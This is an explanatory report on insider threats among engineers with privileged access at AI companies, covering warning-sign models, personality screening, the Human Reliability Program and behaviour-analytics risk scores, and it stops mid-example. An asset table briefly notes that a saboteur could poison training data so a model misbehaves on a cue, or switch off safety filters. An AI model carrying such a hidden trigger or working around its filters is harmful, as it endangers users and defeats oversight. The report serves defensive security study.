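# Insider threat indicators among engineers with privileged access to AI systems, and how they are weighed against privacy

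## What an insider threat is, and what AI engineers can reach

An insider threat is the possibility that a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, information or premises will use that access to do harm, intentionally or not. Banks, hospitals and armies have long faced this problem. It is especially serious for companies that train large AI models, because a single set of files can hold the product of years of work, and the engineers who build and run the models need access to those files or the systems around them. Employers therefore look for warning signs in their staff, such as money trouble, a grudge, odd hours or unusual downloads. This means monitoring many people who have done nothing wrong, and privacy and employment law limit how far an employer may go.

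Security specialists do not agree on who counts as an insider. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's guidance page, *Defining Insider Threats*, includes any person who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources. This covers contractors, repair staff and people who have left the organisation. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is narrower. It defines an insider as an authorised user who uses a system in a way that those who granted the access did not approve. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security, also uses a narrower definition, in which an insider is a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways.

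Defining an insider as anyone with a badge, rather than only as a traitor, expands the targets of an insider programme from a handful of people, or none, to the entire workforce. The broader definition fits a discussion of monitoring because an employer has to decide whom to watch before it knows who will betray it.

Insiders with privileged access can do far more damage than others. Privileged access is permission beyond an ordinary user's, such as the ability to copy a model's files or change the settings of a live system. The *Issue Brief* on security from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends "least privilege", under which each person gets only the access that the job requires. It also recommends that security-critical tasks require two or more privileged administrators acting together. Both rules limit what one person can do alone, and an employer can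 apply them without knowing anything about that person's debts or state of mind.

### Malicious, careless and captured insiders

A malicious insider acts for personal gain or to settle a grievance. CISA gives the example of people who want to "get even" over a missed promotion or bonus, or a dismissal. A careless insider means no harm, and CISA distinguishes negligent insiders from accidental ones. A negligent employee knows the rules but ignores them, for instance by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. An accidental insider might mistype an email address and send a sensitive document to a competitor. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, attributes a large portion of insider risk to people with no bad intent.

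In other cases, someone else has taken over an insider's account or won their loyalty. An attacker who steals a password or infects a laptop can work under the employee's name, and the logs will attribute the activity to the employee. According to RAND, the breach of the password-manager company LastPass began this way, through a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

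Capturing a person's loyalty takes more patience. A recruiter may ask for a small improper favour, such as a copy of one file, and then threaten to report the employee unless more follows. RAND stresses that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for. An engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear from someone who claims to agree, and never learn that a foreign intelligence service was behind the approach. Such a service can also train someone before they apply for the job. Martin and Mercer consider this less common, since most known insiders turn after they join, but known cases tend to leave out well-prepared plants because they are hard to detect. If most insiders do turn later, a background check at hiring will miss them, which is the main reason to look for signs during employment.

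These types leave different traces. Debt or resentment might come before a bribe, but neither helps detect a stolen password, because its owner may have no debts or grievances. A login from an unfamiliar machine can expose a stolen account, but not an engineer who sells secrets using their usual machine.

The harms differ too. Theft is taking something of value, say for a new employer. Leaking is passing on information without permission, often to the press or the public. Some leaks are protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. Espionage is secret collection for a foreign state or a rival. An engineer copying a file may be doing any of these, because they differ mostly in where the file ends up and why. Sabotage, the deliberate damage of systems or work, need not send any data out, so software that monitors only outgoing data can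 miss it.

### What technical staff can reach

Under least privilege no single engineer could touch everything in the table below, but somebody on the technical staff works with each item.

| Asset | What it is | What a misuse could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training that make up a model | A thief can run the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring; a saboteur can alter its behaviour |
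| Training data | The text, images and human ratings from which a model learns | A copy can expose private or licensed material; a saboteur can add examples that teach the model to misbehave on a cue |
| Training code | The programs that prepare the data and run the training | A rival saves months of engineering; a small deliberate error can waste an expensive training run |
| Research ideas | Methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper | A rival with enough computing power can improve every model it trains from then on |
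| System prompts | Standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything | Publication shows outsiders how the company steers the model; an unauthorised edit can change the answers that every user gets |
| Safety filters | Software that screens requests and answers for dangerous content | Someone who switches a filter off, or describes its gaps to outsiders, can open the way to help with weapons or hacking |
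| Credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems | The holder may reach any of the items above, under a colleague's name |

Weights get the most attention because stealing them spares a thief the expense of training a model. Building a frontier model from scratch takes data, improved algorithms and a great deal of computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only machines to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the model before training), which might be inferable from the weights. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent for about 750 words.

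System prompts and safety filters get much less attention. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and leaves out model integrity as a separate subject. Its scheme therefore provides little protection against an engineer who secretly loosens a filter without stealing anything.

### Why weights can be locked up and ideas cannot

Frontier model weights take up terabytes, which makes them slow to copy out. Sending one terabyte over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, which gives a security team time to notice. Most work with the weights does not require direct access to the file. An engineer who wants to test a change can send a job to a guarded server, which runs the model and returns the results. The company can keep every copy on a few such servers rather than on laptops, and build the software between engineers and the servers so that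 it answers requests without releasing the weights.

Experts disagree about how tightly to restrict access to model weights. RAND interviewed more than thirty experts, and some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as strongly about capping the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some considered a cap an excellent safeguard, while others thought it would be useless and would get in the way of legitimate work.

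The architecture is harder to protect because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many people need to know it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), addresses this problem for research ideas in general. It defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Such insights are valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

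A single training recipe can exist as code on a laptop, as a design document, as slides for executives and in the memories of the people who worked it out, so securing the code does not protect the other three. Valuable information can also be brief. Experts who took part in the study pointed out that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind large language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

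Whether a stolen idea is worth more than stolen weights depends on the thief. Weights provide a model that works immediately, whereas an idea, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, can be applied to successive generations of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had obtained the technique before publication could have used it to make every later model more useful. A thief without computing power and skilled staff would have struggled to use it but could still have sold it.

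Much of this rests on expert judgement. The later report drew on twenty specialists, who rated recruiting and manipulating people as a highly feasible route for attackers at every skill level. Their informed opinion deserves weight, but it is not a count of incidents, and a count based on logs would miss secrets passed on in conversation.

RAND grades defences on five security levels, by the attacker each should stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers opportunistic professional hackers. Neither is built for insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, specifically a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher acting alone, and it also covers criminal gangs. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading intelligence services, which can include recruiting or planting an employee. SL5 covers those services' top-priority operations,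 a standard that RAND considered out of reach in 2024.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply a parallel scale to ideas. A company protecting weights can put much of its effort into guarding the file, but protecting ideas requires more measures directed at staff. The third level includes spot checks on employees and behaviour analytics, software that learns a user's normal activity and scores departures from it. The fourth adds duties to report relationships, strict rules on foreign travel and reviews of what employees publish. Because planted agents remain difficult to detect, it also divides research into sealed compartments so that an agent would reach only one area. The fifth level adds on-site living quarters. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection might be necessary and would be costly, but they disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justify the expense.

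### Signs and proof

An indicator is an observable sign that is more common among people who go on to do harm than among people who do not, so it raises the probability of an insider act without proving one. A leading indicator appears before the harm, while someone can still act on it. CISA wants ordinary employees to recognise behavioural signs of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the agency revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026, adding material on remote work, the use of AI to deceive, and departures that go badly.

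If an engineer copies a large training dataset to a temporary disk on the company's own network at midnight, the log shows the account, the time, the number of gigabytes and the destination. It would show the same thing whether the copying was routine or the first step in a theft. The engineer might have a training run starting at six, and be replacing a copy that contained a corrupted file while the network is quiet. Or the engineer might have accepted a job with a rival, and plan to resign on Friday and move the data to a private account over the weekend.

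If the guilty version is true, the copy is a leading indicator, because the data is still inside the company and a question the next morning might stop the rest. The weekend upload would be exfiltration, the movement of data out of the organisation, and by then the employer would be dealing with a loss. But nobody can tell from the copy alone which version is true. How suspicious it is depends on how often engineers on that team copy data at night for good reasons, which may be most weeks if training runs start at all hours.

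Evidence of wrongdoing is a fact that would be hard to explain if the engineer were innocent, such as the upload to the private account or a false answer to a direct question. A work order requesting the copy would suggest innocence. The log of the copy contains none of this, so an employer who wants to know has to check the work orders, then the engineer's messages, then perhaps dealings with the rival. Each step reveals more about the engineer, guilty or not. This raises the questions of how much an employer may monitor and what it can learn by doing so.

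## Personality, stress and conduct at work as warning signs

A log of copied files seldom shows why someone copied them, so many security programmes also consider the account holder's temperament, debts, grudges and trouble at home. Shaw and Sellers described the leading model for this, the critical pathway, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in a CIA journal in 2015.

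Shaw and Sellers drew on studies and case files of American insiders who had spied, leaked secrets, sabotaged computers or killed colleagues. From these they identified the four parts of their model: predispositions the offender brought to the job, stressors in the offender's life, concerning behaviours that coworkers could have seen, and problematic responses by the organisation. They argue that risk rises as these accumulate, and that they tend to appear in roughly that order.

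### An engineer on the critical pathway

Ellen, a hypothetical engineer, works at an AI company and can copy its model weights. She is good at her job and takes criticism badly. A previous employer once disciplined her for sharing a password.

A predisposition is a lasting trait or history that a person brings to the job, and Shaw and Sellers would count both of Ellen's. Their list covers psychiatric and medical conditions that affect judgement, a difficult personality or poor social skills, past rule-breaking, ties to people who might want to harm the employer, and unusual travel. The supporting figures vary in strength. In a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol, but only 30 percent of people who had attacked the computer systems of critical infrastructure had significant earlier violations, such as arrests for violence or fraud. The example given for travel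 is Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba. She had spent summers with her family in Puerto Rico and a college year in Madrid, but many innocent people have similar travel histories.

A stressor is an event or condition that puts a person under strain. In March the company gives the team-lead job Ellen wanted to a colleague she trained. Her father is ill, and she is paying for his care. Setbacks at work are common in the case files. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 78 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review, before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 percent had one before they handed over secrets. Family trouble can matter too. Thomas Dolce, an Army employee who spied, lost his mother suddenly and learned about a year later that his wife had cancer. She died about three years after that, and he did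 most of his spying during her illness.

At this point Ellen has done nothing wrong, and her manager has his easiest chance to change what happens next. He could explain the decision in person, tell her what would count in her favour next time, and lighten her workload while her father is ill. Instead she learns of the decision from a company-wide email.

Concerning behaviour is observable conduct at work that may signal rising risk. Over the next two months Ellen stops coming to meetings and picks fights with the new lead. She twice copies internal research documents to a personal laptop, which the company forbids. In one study, 80 percent of offenders had come to their employers' attention through such conduct, including lateness, arguments and security violations. Sometimes the conduct resembles the later offence. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, hacked into his supervisor's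 computer. Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave WikiLeaks a large collection of classified files in 2010, had posted a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility.

Because of the laptop, Ellen's manager has a reason to act without relying on any theory about her personality. He can ask about the copies, have her delete them, and limit her access to the weights to what her current work needs. The lost promotion might also come up when they talk.

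Managers often do nothing. Coworkers may keep quiet because they fear ruining a career or provoking revenge, and privacy rules and office boundaries keep some of the information apart. But Shaw and Sellers also describe harsh reactions that made matters worse. One company dismissed its chief information officer for using the post to monitor executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and after he was caught he blamed the abrupt and humiliating way security staff had treated him, though he had an interest in saying so. In the study of infrastructure attacks, dismissed employees committed more than 80 percent of the sabotage.

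Suppose guards march an engineer out on a Friday in front of her team, while a key she set up for an automated job still gives access to the server. She has just been humiliated and still has the means to retaliate. The Army made a similar mistake with Manning. After a violent episode and a demotion, and with a discharge already planned, it took away Manning's weapon but not the access to classified systems. It would be better to dismiss the engineer privately and politely, and to revoke every credential within the same hour.

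Shaw and Sellers hold that mitigating factors or a good intervention can take a person off the path, though they say little about which ones work. In a later article on the model's development, Shaw stresses what he calls "enlightened management", in which managers understand employees' difficulties and discuss these with them. Friends, savings or the prospect of another job might also help. Therapy often reduces risk, but Shaw warns security managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is no longer a potential threat, because in many cases therapy did not prevent the act.

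Other people may notice an insider's plans even at a late stage. In research on attacks in banking and finance that Shaw and Sellers cite, the planning was noticeable in 37 percent of cases. In 31 percent, another person, most often a coworker, had specific information about the insider's plans. A colleague who hears an engineer say over lunch that she plans to take her work with her may therefore know more than any risk score could show, though in most of those attacks there was no such colleague.

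Ellen's story is invented and fits the model too neatly. A real person in her position would most likely complain for a while, find another job and take nothing.

### Twelve indicators and the people who rated them

Ellen's manager would have to judge for himself how worrying her conduct was. *Identifying at-Risk Employees* (Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues, 2010) tries to make that judgement more consistent by turning it into a score. The researchers, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reviewed the literature and then asked the laboratory's managers and human resources staff what worrying employees do. They wanted behaviour a manager could see and write down, so that nobody would need to take a personality test.

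The result was a list of twelve indicators. Human resources experts estimated the frequencies in the table below, which refer to research scientists whose behaviour is severe enough to cause concern. The ranks are averages from ten other raters, who ordered the indicators by how much each would worry them on its own.

| Indicator | What a manager would see | Estimated share of staff in a year | Average rank (1 = most worrying) |
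|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard for authority | Ignores rules, or thinks they apply only to others | 7.5% | 2.0 |
| Disgruntlement | Lasting discontent, for instance over pay or a missed promotion | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| Anger management issues | Bottles up rage, holds strong grudges | 1.9% | 3.2 |
| Confrontational behaviour | Argues aggressively, bullies or intimidates | 6.3% | 4.5 |
| Disengagement | Withdraws from colleagues, avoids meetings | 4.0% | 5.2 |
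| Difficulty accepting feedback | Takes criticism personally, may cover up errors | 6.0% | 6.1 |
| Self-centredness | Disregards other people's needs and wishes | 10.0% | 6.5 |
| Stress | Appears to be under strain that is hard to handle | 3.0% | 7.9 |
| Poor performance | Has received a warning, bad review or other corrective action | 2.0% | 8.9 |
| Lack of dependability | Breaks promises and commitments | 3.8% | 9.4 |
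| Personal issues | Lets private problems interfere with work | 8.0% | 9.9 |
| Absenteeism | Is often away without explanation | 1.0% | 11.6 |

The researchers first asked the experts to give the frequencies as probabilities, but the figures seemed too high. They then asked how many cases a year the experts would expect among about 4,000 employees, and trusted those answers more. On those estimates, about 400 employees would show severe self-centredness in a given year. The researchers note that the trait is thought to grow more common at the laboratory as staff become more senior.

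Twelve indicators, each present or absent, make 4,096 possible combinations, far too many to rate by hand. Two experts therefore rated 110 invented employees with up to five indicators each. The researchers used these ratings to train a Bayesian network, a program that links variables by probabilities, to estimate the risk for the other combinations. They then compared its scores for 61 cases with the same two experts' ratings. The two sets matched closely, with an R² of 0.92 (R² measures how much of the variation in one set of numbers the other accounts for, and 1 is a perfect match). This showed mainly that the network could reproduce these two experts' judgments.

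In a harder test, nine human resources professionals and one line manager sorted 24 invented employees from "no concern" to "highest concern". The researchers trained the network on nine raters at a time and tested it on the tenth. R² fell to about 0.60. A simple count of indicators did much worse, at 0.25, so the raters gave some signs more weight than others. But an ordinary weighted sum did almost as well as the network, at 0.59.

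One of the invented employees, Adam, resembles Ellen. When he did not get a one-year assignment away from the office that he had badly wanted, he held a grudge and then broke company rules. All ten raters scored him between 81 and 96 on a scale that ended just below 100, and his average of 89 was the highest in the study. They agreed far less about an employee who was only withdrawn and stressed, whose scores ranged from 1 to 74. One rater considered disengagement the most worrying of the twelve indicators, and another the least.

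Such ratings can show that experienced staff agree on what a dangerous employee looks like, and that a program can apply their view more consistently than a tired manager might. Because the test included no real thefts, it could not show whether that view is correct. If all ten raters wrongly believed that engineers who sulk are more likely to steal, the program would reproduce their mistake and still score 0.60. Greitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest validation would follow employees over time and compare predictions with events, which was beyond their study.

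The researchers are less careful about how to use the scores. They suggest that a gap in the network's output, between employees with at least one of the five most heavily weighted indicators and those with none, could be a natural threshold for closer monitoring. But the gap comes from the weights that people gave the indicators, so it reflects when raters become worried and may have little to do with when employees start to steal.

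*Identifying At-Risk Employees* (Greitzer, Kangas and colleagues, 2012) and *Psychosocial Modeling of Insider Threat Risk* (Greitzer, Kangas and colleagues, 2013) again compared later versions of the model with the judgements of human resources and management professionals. The 2013 paper also added a method for inferring personality from the words in emails.

### Should an employer test everyone's personality?

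The twelve indicators appear only after an employee has started to behave badly. An employer could test personality earlier, at hiring, and base the test on either of two well-known schemes from psychology.

The Big Five describes personality as five traits, each scored from low to high. Extraversion is being outgoing and sociable, agreeableness is being warm and compassionate, and conscientiousness is being organised and keeping to rules. Neuroticism is a tendency to be anxious and temperamental. Openness to experience covers curiosity and an interest in ideas and art.

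The Dark Triad is a group of three unpleasant personality traits. Narcissists feel entitled to admiration and react badly to criticism. Psychopathy combines impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and remorse. Machiavellianism is calculated manipulation for one's own ends. A person can have all three traits to some degree without having a psychiatric disorder.

These traits interest security staff because a narcissistic engineer may think that the rule about personal laptops doesn't apply to them, and an engineer low in agreeableness may quarrel with colleagues and end up with a grievance. The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, studied whether the department should psychologically screen most or all of its military, civilian and contractor applicants. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019)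 began with the critical pathway. If predispositions come first on the path, screening for them might keep some future attackers out.

Three researchers reviewed the unclassified literature. Between December 2018 and April 2019 they also interviewed nine experts by telephone, one from the Defense Department and eight from other federal agencies. Eight of the experts were clinical psychologists and one was a social-personality psychologist. The researchers asked about the precursors of insider attacks, the design of psychological tests, and the benefits and drawbacks of using them. They then sent the experts their notes for correction, and six replied.

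Several studies linked low agreeableness and low extraversion to the risk of insider attack, and others linked the Dark Triad to lying, bullying and minor crime. Among customer service staff, conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable people broke fewer workplace rules. The agreeable ones behaved better partly because they were happier in their jobs, which an employer can influence. But a good deal of this research concerns everyday misconduct, such as rudeness to customers, which is very different from stealing secrets.

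Baweja and colleagues concluded that large-scale screening would be premature, partly because of its cost. A proper assessment takes trained staff, more than one test and several sources of information. The only procedure they found that was designed specifically for security takes a clinician three to three and a half hours per person, including scoring. At that rate, a clinician working full-time on these assessments could complete about 600 a year.

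Another reason was faking. Research cited in the paper suggests that between 24 and 50 percent of job applicants deliberately distort their answers to look better. Planted agents would have the strongest motive to do this, so a questionnaire may work worst on the people an intelligence service has prepared. The paper recommends established tests with questions that expose implausible patterns of answers. But websites already coach people in beating such tests, and mandatory screening would probably bring those sites more visitors.

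Closer scrutiny can also harm honest staff by damaging morale and making them feel singled out. Applicants and employees who fear a mark on their record may avoid treatment for mental health problems, which can then get worse.

Even if a personality test were inexpensive and impossible to fake, employers would still not know whom to reject. The links between traits and insider attacks are probably small on average, and nobody knows how narcissistic or disagreeable a person must be before the risk becomes serious. Introversion and narcissism are also common, so a test for them would flag many harmless people, and an AI laboratory that rejected every introverted engineer would struggle to hire enough staff.

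All nine experts in the report, however, wanted the department to screen more applicants, though not every applicant. The report recommends starting with the highest-risk jobs, using a first assessment to select a smaller group for thorough evaluation, and testing people again during their careers when a colleague or supervisor reports a concern. It also points out that preventing even one attack could be very valuable. This is a fair argument for screening people in a few sensitive posts, if the screening works. The experts' enthusiasm should carry somewhat less weight because they were chosen for their expertise in psychological assessment, and the report warns that people from other fields might see the matter differently.

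The paper's conclusion also claims more than the evidence supports. It calls it "unequivocal" that predispositions are relevant to the risk of insider attack. Two pages later, the paper says that evidence on the strength of the link, and on how widely it applies, is limited because most of the predispositions come from case studies. That makes predispositions a weak reason to refuse someone a job.

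### The Human Reliability Program

The US Energy Department screens people for a narrower set of jobs. Its Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear explosives or the nuclear material that could be used to make them, as well as some who know the weaknesses in how nuclear transports are protected. The rule that set it up, the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), merged two older programmes.

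The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004), as in force in July 2026, requires everyone in these jobs to be recertified each year. The supervisor reviews the person's conduct, a physician does a medical assessment, a manager evaluates the results, and a security specialist checks the personnel file. Each person also takes random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. A psychologist interviews each person annually and gives a written psychological test at entry and every three years after that. Certain posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph, but the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* explains that this is no longer a general requirement.

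Supervisors must report concerns from a list that overlaps heavily with the critical pathway and the twelve indicators. The list includes repeated financial irresponsibility, hostility towards colleagues or authority, uncontrolled anger, frequent absence, moodiness and the appearance of unusual stress. Staff must report such signs in their colleagues and in themselves. They must also tell the medical staff at once about any physical or mental condition that needs treatment or medication. Anyone who has been off sick for five working days in a row must see the medical staff before resuming normal duties.

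This design answers some of PERSEREC's objections. It concentrates money and expertise on a small number of dangerous jobs, and it checks people repeatedly, so it can catch a change that a test at hiring would miss. A psychologist who has met someone every year can also compare their current answers with earlier ones. But the side effects remain, because a technician who knows that a prescription for depression must go straight to the programme's doctors has a reason not to ask for one, even though that technician may well be the person who needs it most.

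Under the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a manager can take someone off sensitive duties at once, but the removal is a precaution, not a finding of unfitness, and is not in itself a reason to cut the person's pay. The person must receive written notice within five business days. If the department then revokes the certification, it has to give its reasons and explain how to seek a review. For someone like Ellen, a pause on full pay would be much less provoking than being escorted out. The protection is limited, however, because the rule resolves any doubt about eligibility against the individual.

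Before adding a new kind of job to the screening programme, managers must check whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make screening unnecessary, and must use those controls where practical. An AI company could do the same without hiring psychologists. For example, if engineers can do their work through a server that never releases the model weights, fewer of them need psychological screening.

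It is harder to tell whether the programme prevents insider acts. Baweja and colleagues describe several existing screening programmes as effective, but they do not compare sites that screen with similar sites that do not. An absence of thefts alone would be weak evidence that screening works, because guards, locks and alarms also protect the material.

### What the study of caught offenders leaves out

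Most of the evidence for these warning signs comes from researchers looking back at what preceded the offences of people already caught. This is a sensible way to form hypotheses, and may be the only practical way to begin when attacks are rare, but it is a poor way to test whether a sign predicts anything.

Shaw and Sellers found that 92 percent of the insiders they studied had a bad experience at work before giving secrets to a foreign government. They counted poor reviews, stressful surroundings and friction with other people. They give no comparison figure for loyal employees over the same number of years, so a reader cannot tell how useful such an experience is as a warning sign. It would be almost useless to an employer if 90 percent of loyal employees had one too, but if the figure were 30 percent, it would be about three times as common among the spies and worth noticing.

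People often cite grievances as the classic warning sign of an insider attack. Greitzer and colleagues report a study in which 85 percent of insiders had a grievance before they attacked. To judge whether grievances help predict attacks, researchers would also need to know how many of the insiders' coworkers had one.

Adding a comparison group later does not fully fix this. After an arrest, investigators read years of emails and interview friends, former spouses and old bosses, and they are likely to find drinking, debts and bitter remarks. Nobody searches an ordinary engineer's life so thoroughly, so similar problems there are more likely to go unrecorded. Memory adds to the difference, because a coworker who once thought a colleague was shy may remember that colleague as secretive after the arrest.

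Insiders who get caught may also differ from those who do not. Someone who drinks, shouts at the boss and spends stolen money carelessly is easier to catch than a calm person who plans well. If security services mostly catch angry and chaotic insiders, their case files will make insiders in general look angry and chaotic, and programmes based on those files will keep catching the same kind of person. Those programmes would miss the well-prepared plants whom Martin and Mercer considered difficult to detect.

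The files also mix very different acts. Shaw and Sellers apply the same pathway to Benedict Arnold, who tried to help the British in 1780, to Manning's leak, and to Aaron Alexis, who attacked his colleagues at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. A pattern that fits all three must be very general, and may be of little help in understanding an engineer who copies training code because a rival has offered more money. Shaw and Sellers partly accept this point and recommend using the pathway for general risk and more specific scales for particular acts such as intellectual property theft.

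Shaw and Sellers write that only a small minority of people with these predispositions go on to commit insider acts, and that the ability to predict who will do so is "not well established". This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that analysts could give points to each factor and compare a person's total with those of known cases, though the method would be easy to apply. They also propose using it to help intelligence officers judge which foreign employees are open to recruitment. A foreign service that stole an AI company's file of staff with debts and grudges could use it for the same purpose.

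Academic research has not filled the gap. Ruohonen and Saddiqa (2024), in *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?*, searched eight databases and reviewed 82 papers. They found few studies that followed people over time and a general lack of attempts to validate or repeat earlier results. The papers differed too much in theories, measures and data for anyone to sensibly pool their findings. Most came from computer science, and none of the relevant ones had appeared in a psychology journal.

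The treatment of personality especially troubled Ruohonen and Saddiqa. Many papers used the Big Five without explaining why those traits should matter, perhaps because a popular set of test data on insider threats already includes them. Some treated passing emotions such as anger or sadness as lasting traits, and others did the same with depression, which takes a clinician to diagnose. Results also conflicted. Some researchers counted excitement-seeking, a part of extraversion, as a warning sign, while others found that outgoing people were less likely to offend. Ruohonen and Saddiqa still accept that personality correlates with insider offences, but they found no clear explanation for it. They add that some of the darker traits correlate with good performance in cybersecurity jobs, so an employer who screened out people with those traits might lose some of its best defenders.

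All this weakens the case for scoring people more than it weakens the critical pathway's practical advice. Even if the theory is wrong, managers do little harm by explaining a lost promotion decently, asking about unauthorized copying and closing an account on the day of a dismissal, but they do considerable harm by marking an innocent engineer as a likely thief.

### Revisions to the pathway, and a rival

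Shaw reports that more than 2,000 practitioners have trained in the critical pathway model, and that their experience led to several additions. Early versions focused on strains in an individual's life, but the model now also includes organisational stressors, such as mergers, redundancies and changes of leadership, and community stressors, such as the Covid-19 pandemic. Immaturity is now on its list of predispositions.

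Each factor added to the model probably helps explain some past case. But a merger or a pandemic raises all employees' scores, so it does not help distinguish between them. The more factors the model includes, the more easily an analyst can fit it to any offender after the fact.

Shaw also describes tools that use the pathway to give cases a numerical score. One takes about two hours to score a new case. Analysts complained about the time, so Shaw and a colleague built a shorter index that takes 20 minutes and gives closely similar results. This makes the short version a good substitute for the long one, but it doesn't show whether either can identify future insiders. The agreement between Greitzer's program and its raters left the same question open.

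The model's developers acknowledge many of these gaps and now describe the model as unfinished. They do not know how long the effect of a divorce or a demotion lasts, or whether risk climbs steadily or jumps at some threshold. They mostly add the factors up with equal weights. They accept that some insiders will give no visible sign, and that some people with high scores will never do anything wrong. They think a proper test would compare convicted insiders with people whom investigators suspected and cleared, and with ordinary staff.

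In a pilot of the pathway score, employees with a good record averaged 14.8, people referred for investigation 27.0, and known offenders 51.7. The scores fall in the order the model predicts, which is better evidence than a collection of case histories but still preliminary. Known offenders have the longest files, so scorers have more to count, and a scorer who knows how a case ended may find warning signs more readily.

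According to the 2015 article, "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." A rival framework, Multiple Approach Pathways to Insider Threat (MAP-IT), rejects this. It treats most insider incidents as products of ordinary psychology in ordinary workplaces, and replaces the article's single path with three. On the unintentional path, people who want to be good employees take shortcuts and make mistakes. On the intentional path, people set out to benefit themselves, harm the organisation, or help somebody outside it. Between these is an ambivalent path, for people whose loyalties conflict.

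Ellen would probably be on the ambivalent path. She likes her team and is proud of the model she helped build, but she thinks the company has broken a promise to her. Copying the research documents clashes with her idea of herself as an honest person. Psychologists call the discomfort of such a clash cognitive dissonance, and people often relieve it by changing how they see the act. Ellen might tell herself that she wrote most of the documents, so they are partly hers. She could do this without having a disorder or a dark personality, and a test at hiring would probably not have picked her out.

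The two models lead to different priorities. If insiders are deviant, an employer should find them. MAP-IT's supporters would spend more on improving the workplace through training for careless staff, counselling, better leadership, and ways to settle disputes and raise concerns before anyone takes them elsewhere. They also warn that employees who feel treated as threats may become less loyal, which would increase the risk of insider threats.

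MAP-IT is partly based on research on ordinary workplaces, where there is far more data than on spies, but its account of the three paths rests largely on theory and on well-known cases described in hindsight. One of these is the case of Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a vast collection of secret National Security Agency documents in 2013. A congressional committee described him as a habitual liar who quarrelled with colleagues, whereas he said he had acted on conscience. Both accounts fit MAP-IT if he began on the ambivalent path and moved towards the intentional one. That may well be what happened, but a framework that fits such different accounts is hard to prove wrong.

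The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears. The critical pathway's developers no longer claim there is one type of insider or one fixed route, and MAP-IT allows that dark traits may drive some deliberate offenders. The main remaining dispute is over how many insiders are normal people in bad situations, and case files of caught offenders cannot settle it.

A better study would start before the offence. Baweja and colleagues propose that an employer measure how often staff commit lesser misconduct before and after introducing screening, because insider attacks are too rare to count. This could show whether screening reduces misconduct, although a fall in bullying or lateness would not guarantee a fall in theft. More simply, an AI company could record every engineer who misses a promotion this year and see what they are doing two years later, including the many who were resentful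 for a month and then worked as normal.

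## How monitoring software turns activity into a risk score

A company's computers record most of what an engineer does on them, and behaviour analytics software turns those records into a risk score. A high score means that something unusual happened. An analyst then has to find out whether the engineer did anything wrong.

### From a log entry to an alert

Monitoring software works from logs. Identity systems record the time, device and location of each login. File servers and code repositories record who opened, copied or changed what, network equipment records transfers, and door readers record badge scans. The insider threat laboratory at MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, also uses data from web proxies (which handle staff internet traffic), tools that look for sensitive data leaving the employer's systems, and investigators' case notes.

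One log entry means little, so the software turns many entries into features, which are numbers such as logins per day, gigabytes downloaded, or files opened outside the team's own folders. In *The Cert Dataset Decade*, Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) reviewed 131 studies of detection software and found that daily counts and averages were standard features. They also found that the choice of features affected performance more than the complexity of the model did.

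The software also needs a baseline, a description of normal activity. Sentinel, Microsoft's security product, builds baselines from between ten days and six months of activity, for each user and for a group of peers that the software selects. According to Microsoft's *Understand behavioral analytics*, it also compares activity with that of the whole organisation and checks for unusual places and devices. Splunk, a competing product, also extracts features, builds baselines, detects deviations and assigns risk scores.

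Take Ellen, the hypothetical engineer who lost a promotion. Over the past three months she has downloaded an average of 40 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 10 (a measure of how far her days typically fall from the average). On Tuesday she downloads 75 gigabytes. A simple anomaly score is the distance from her average, counted in standard deviations:

(75 − 40) ÷ 10 = 3.5

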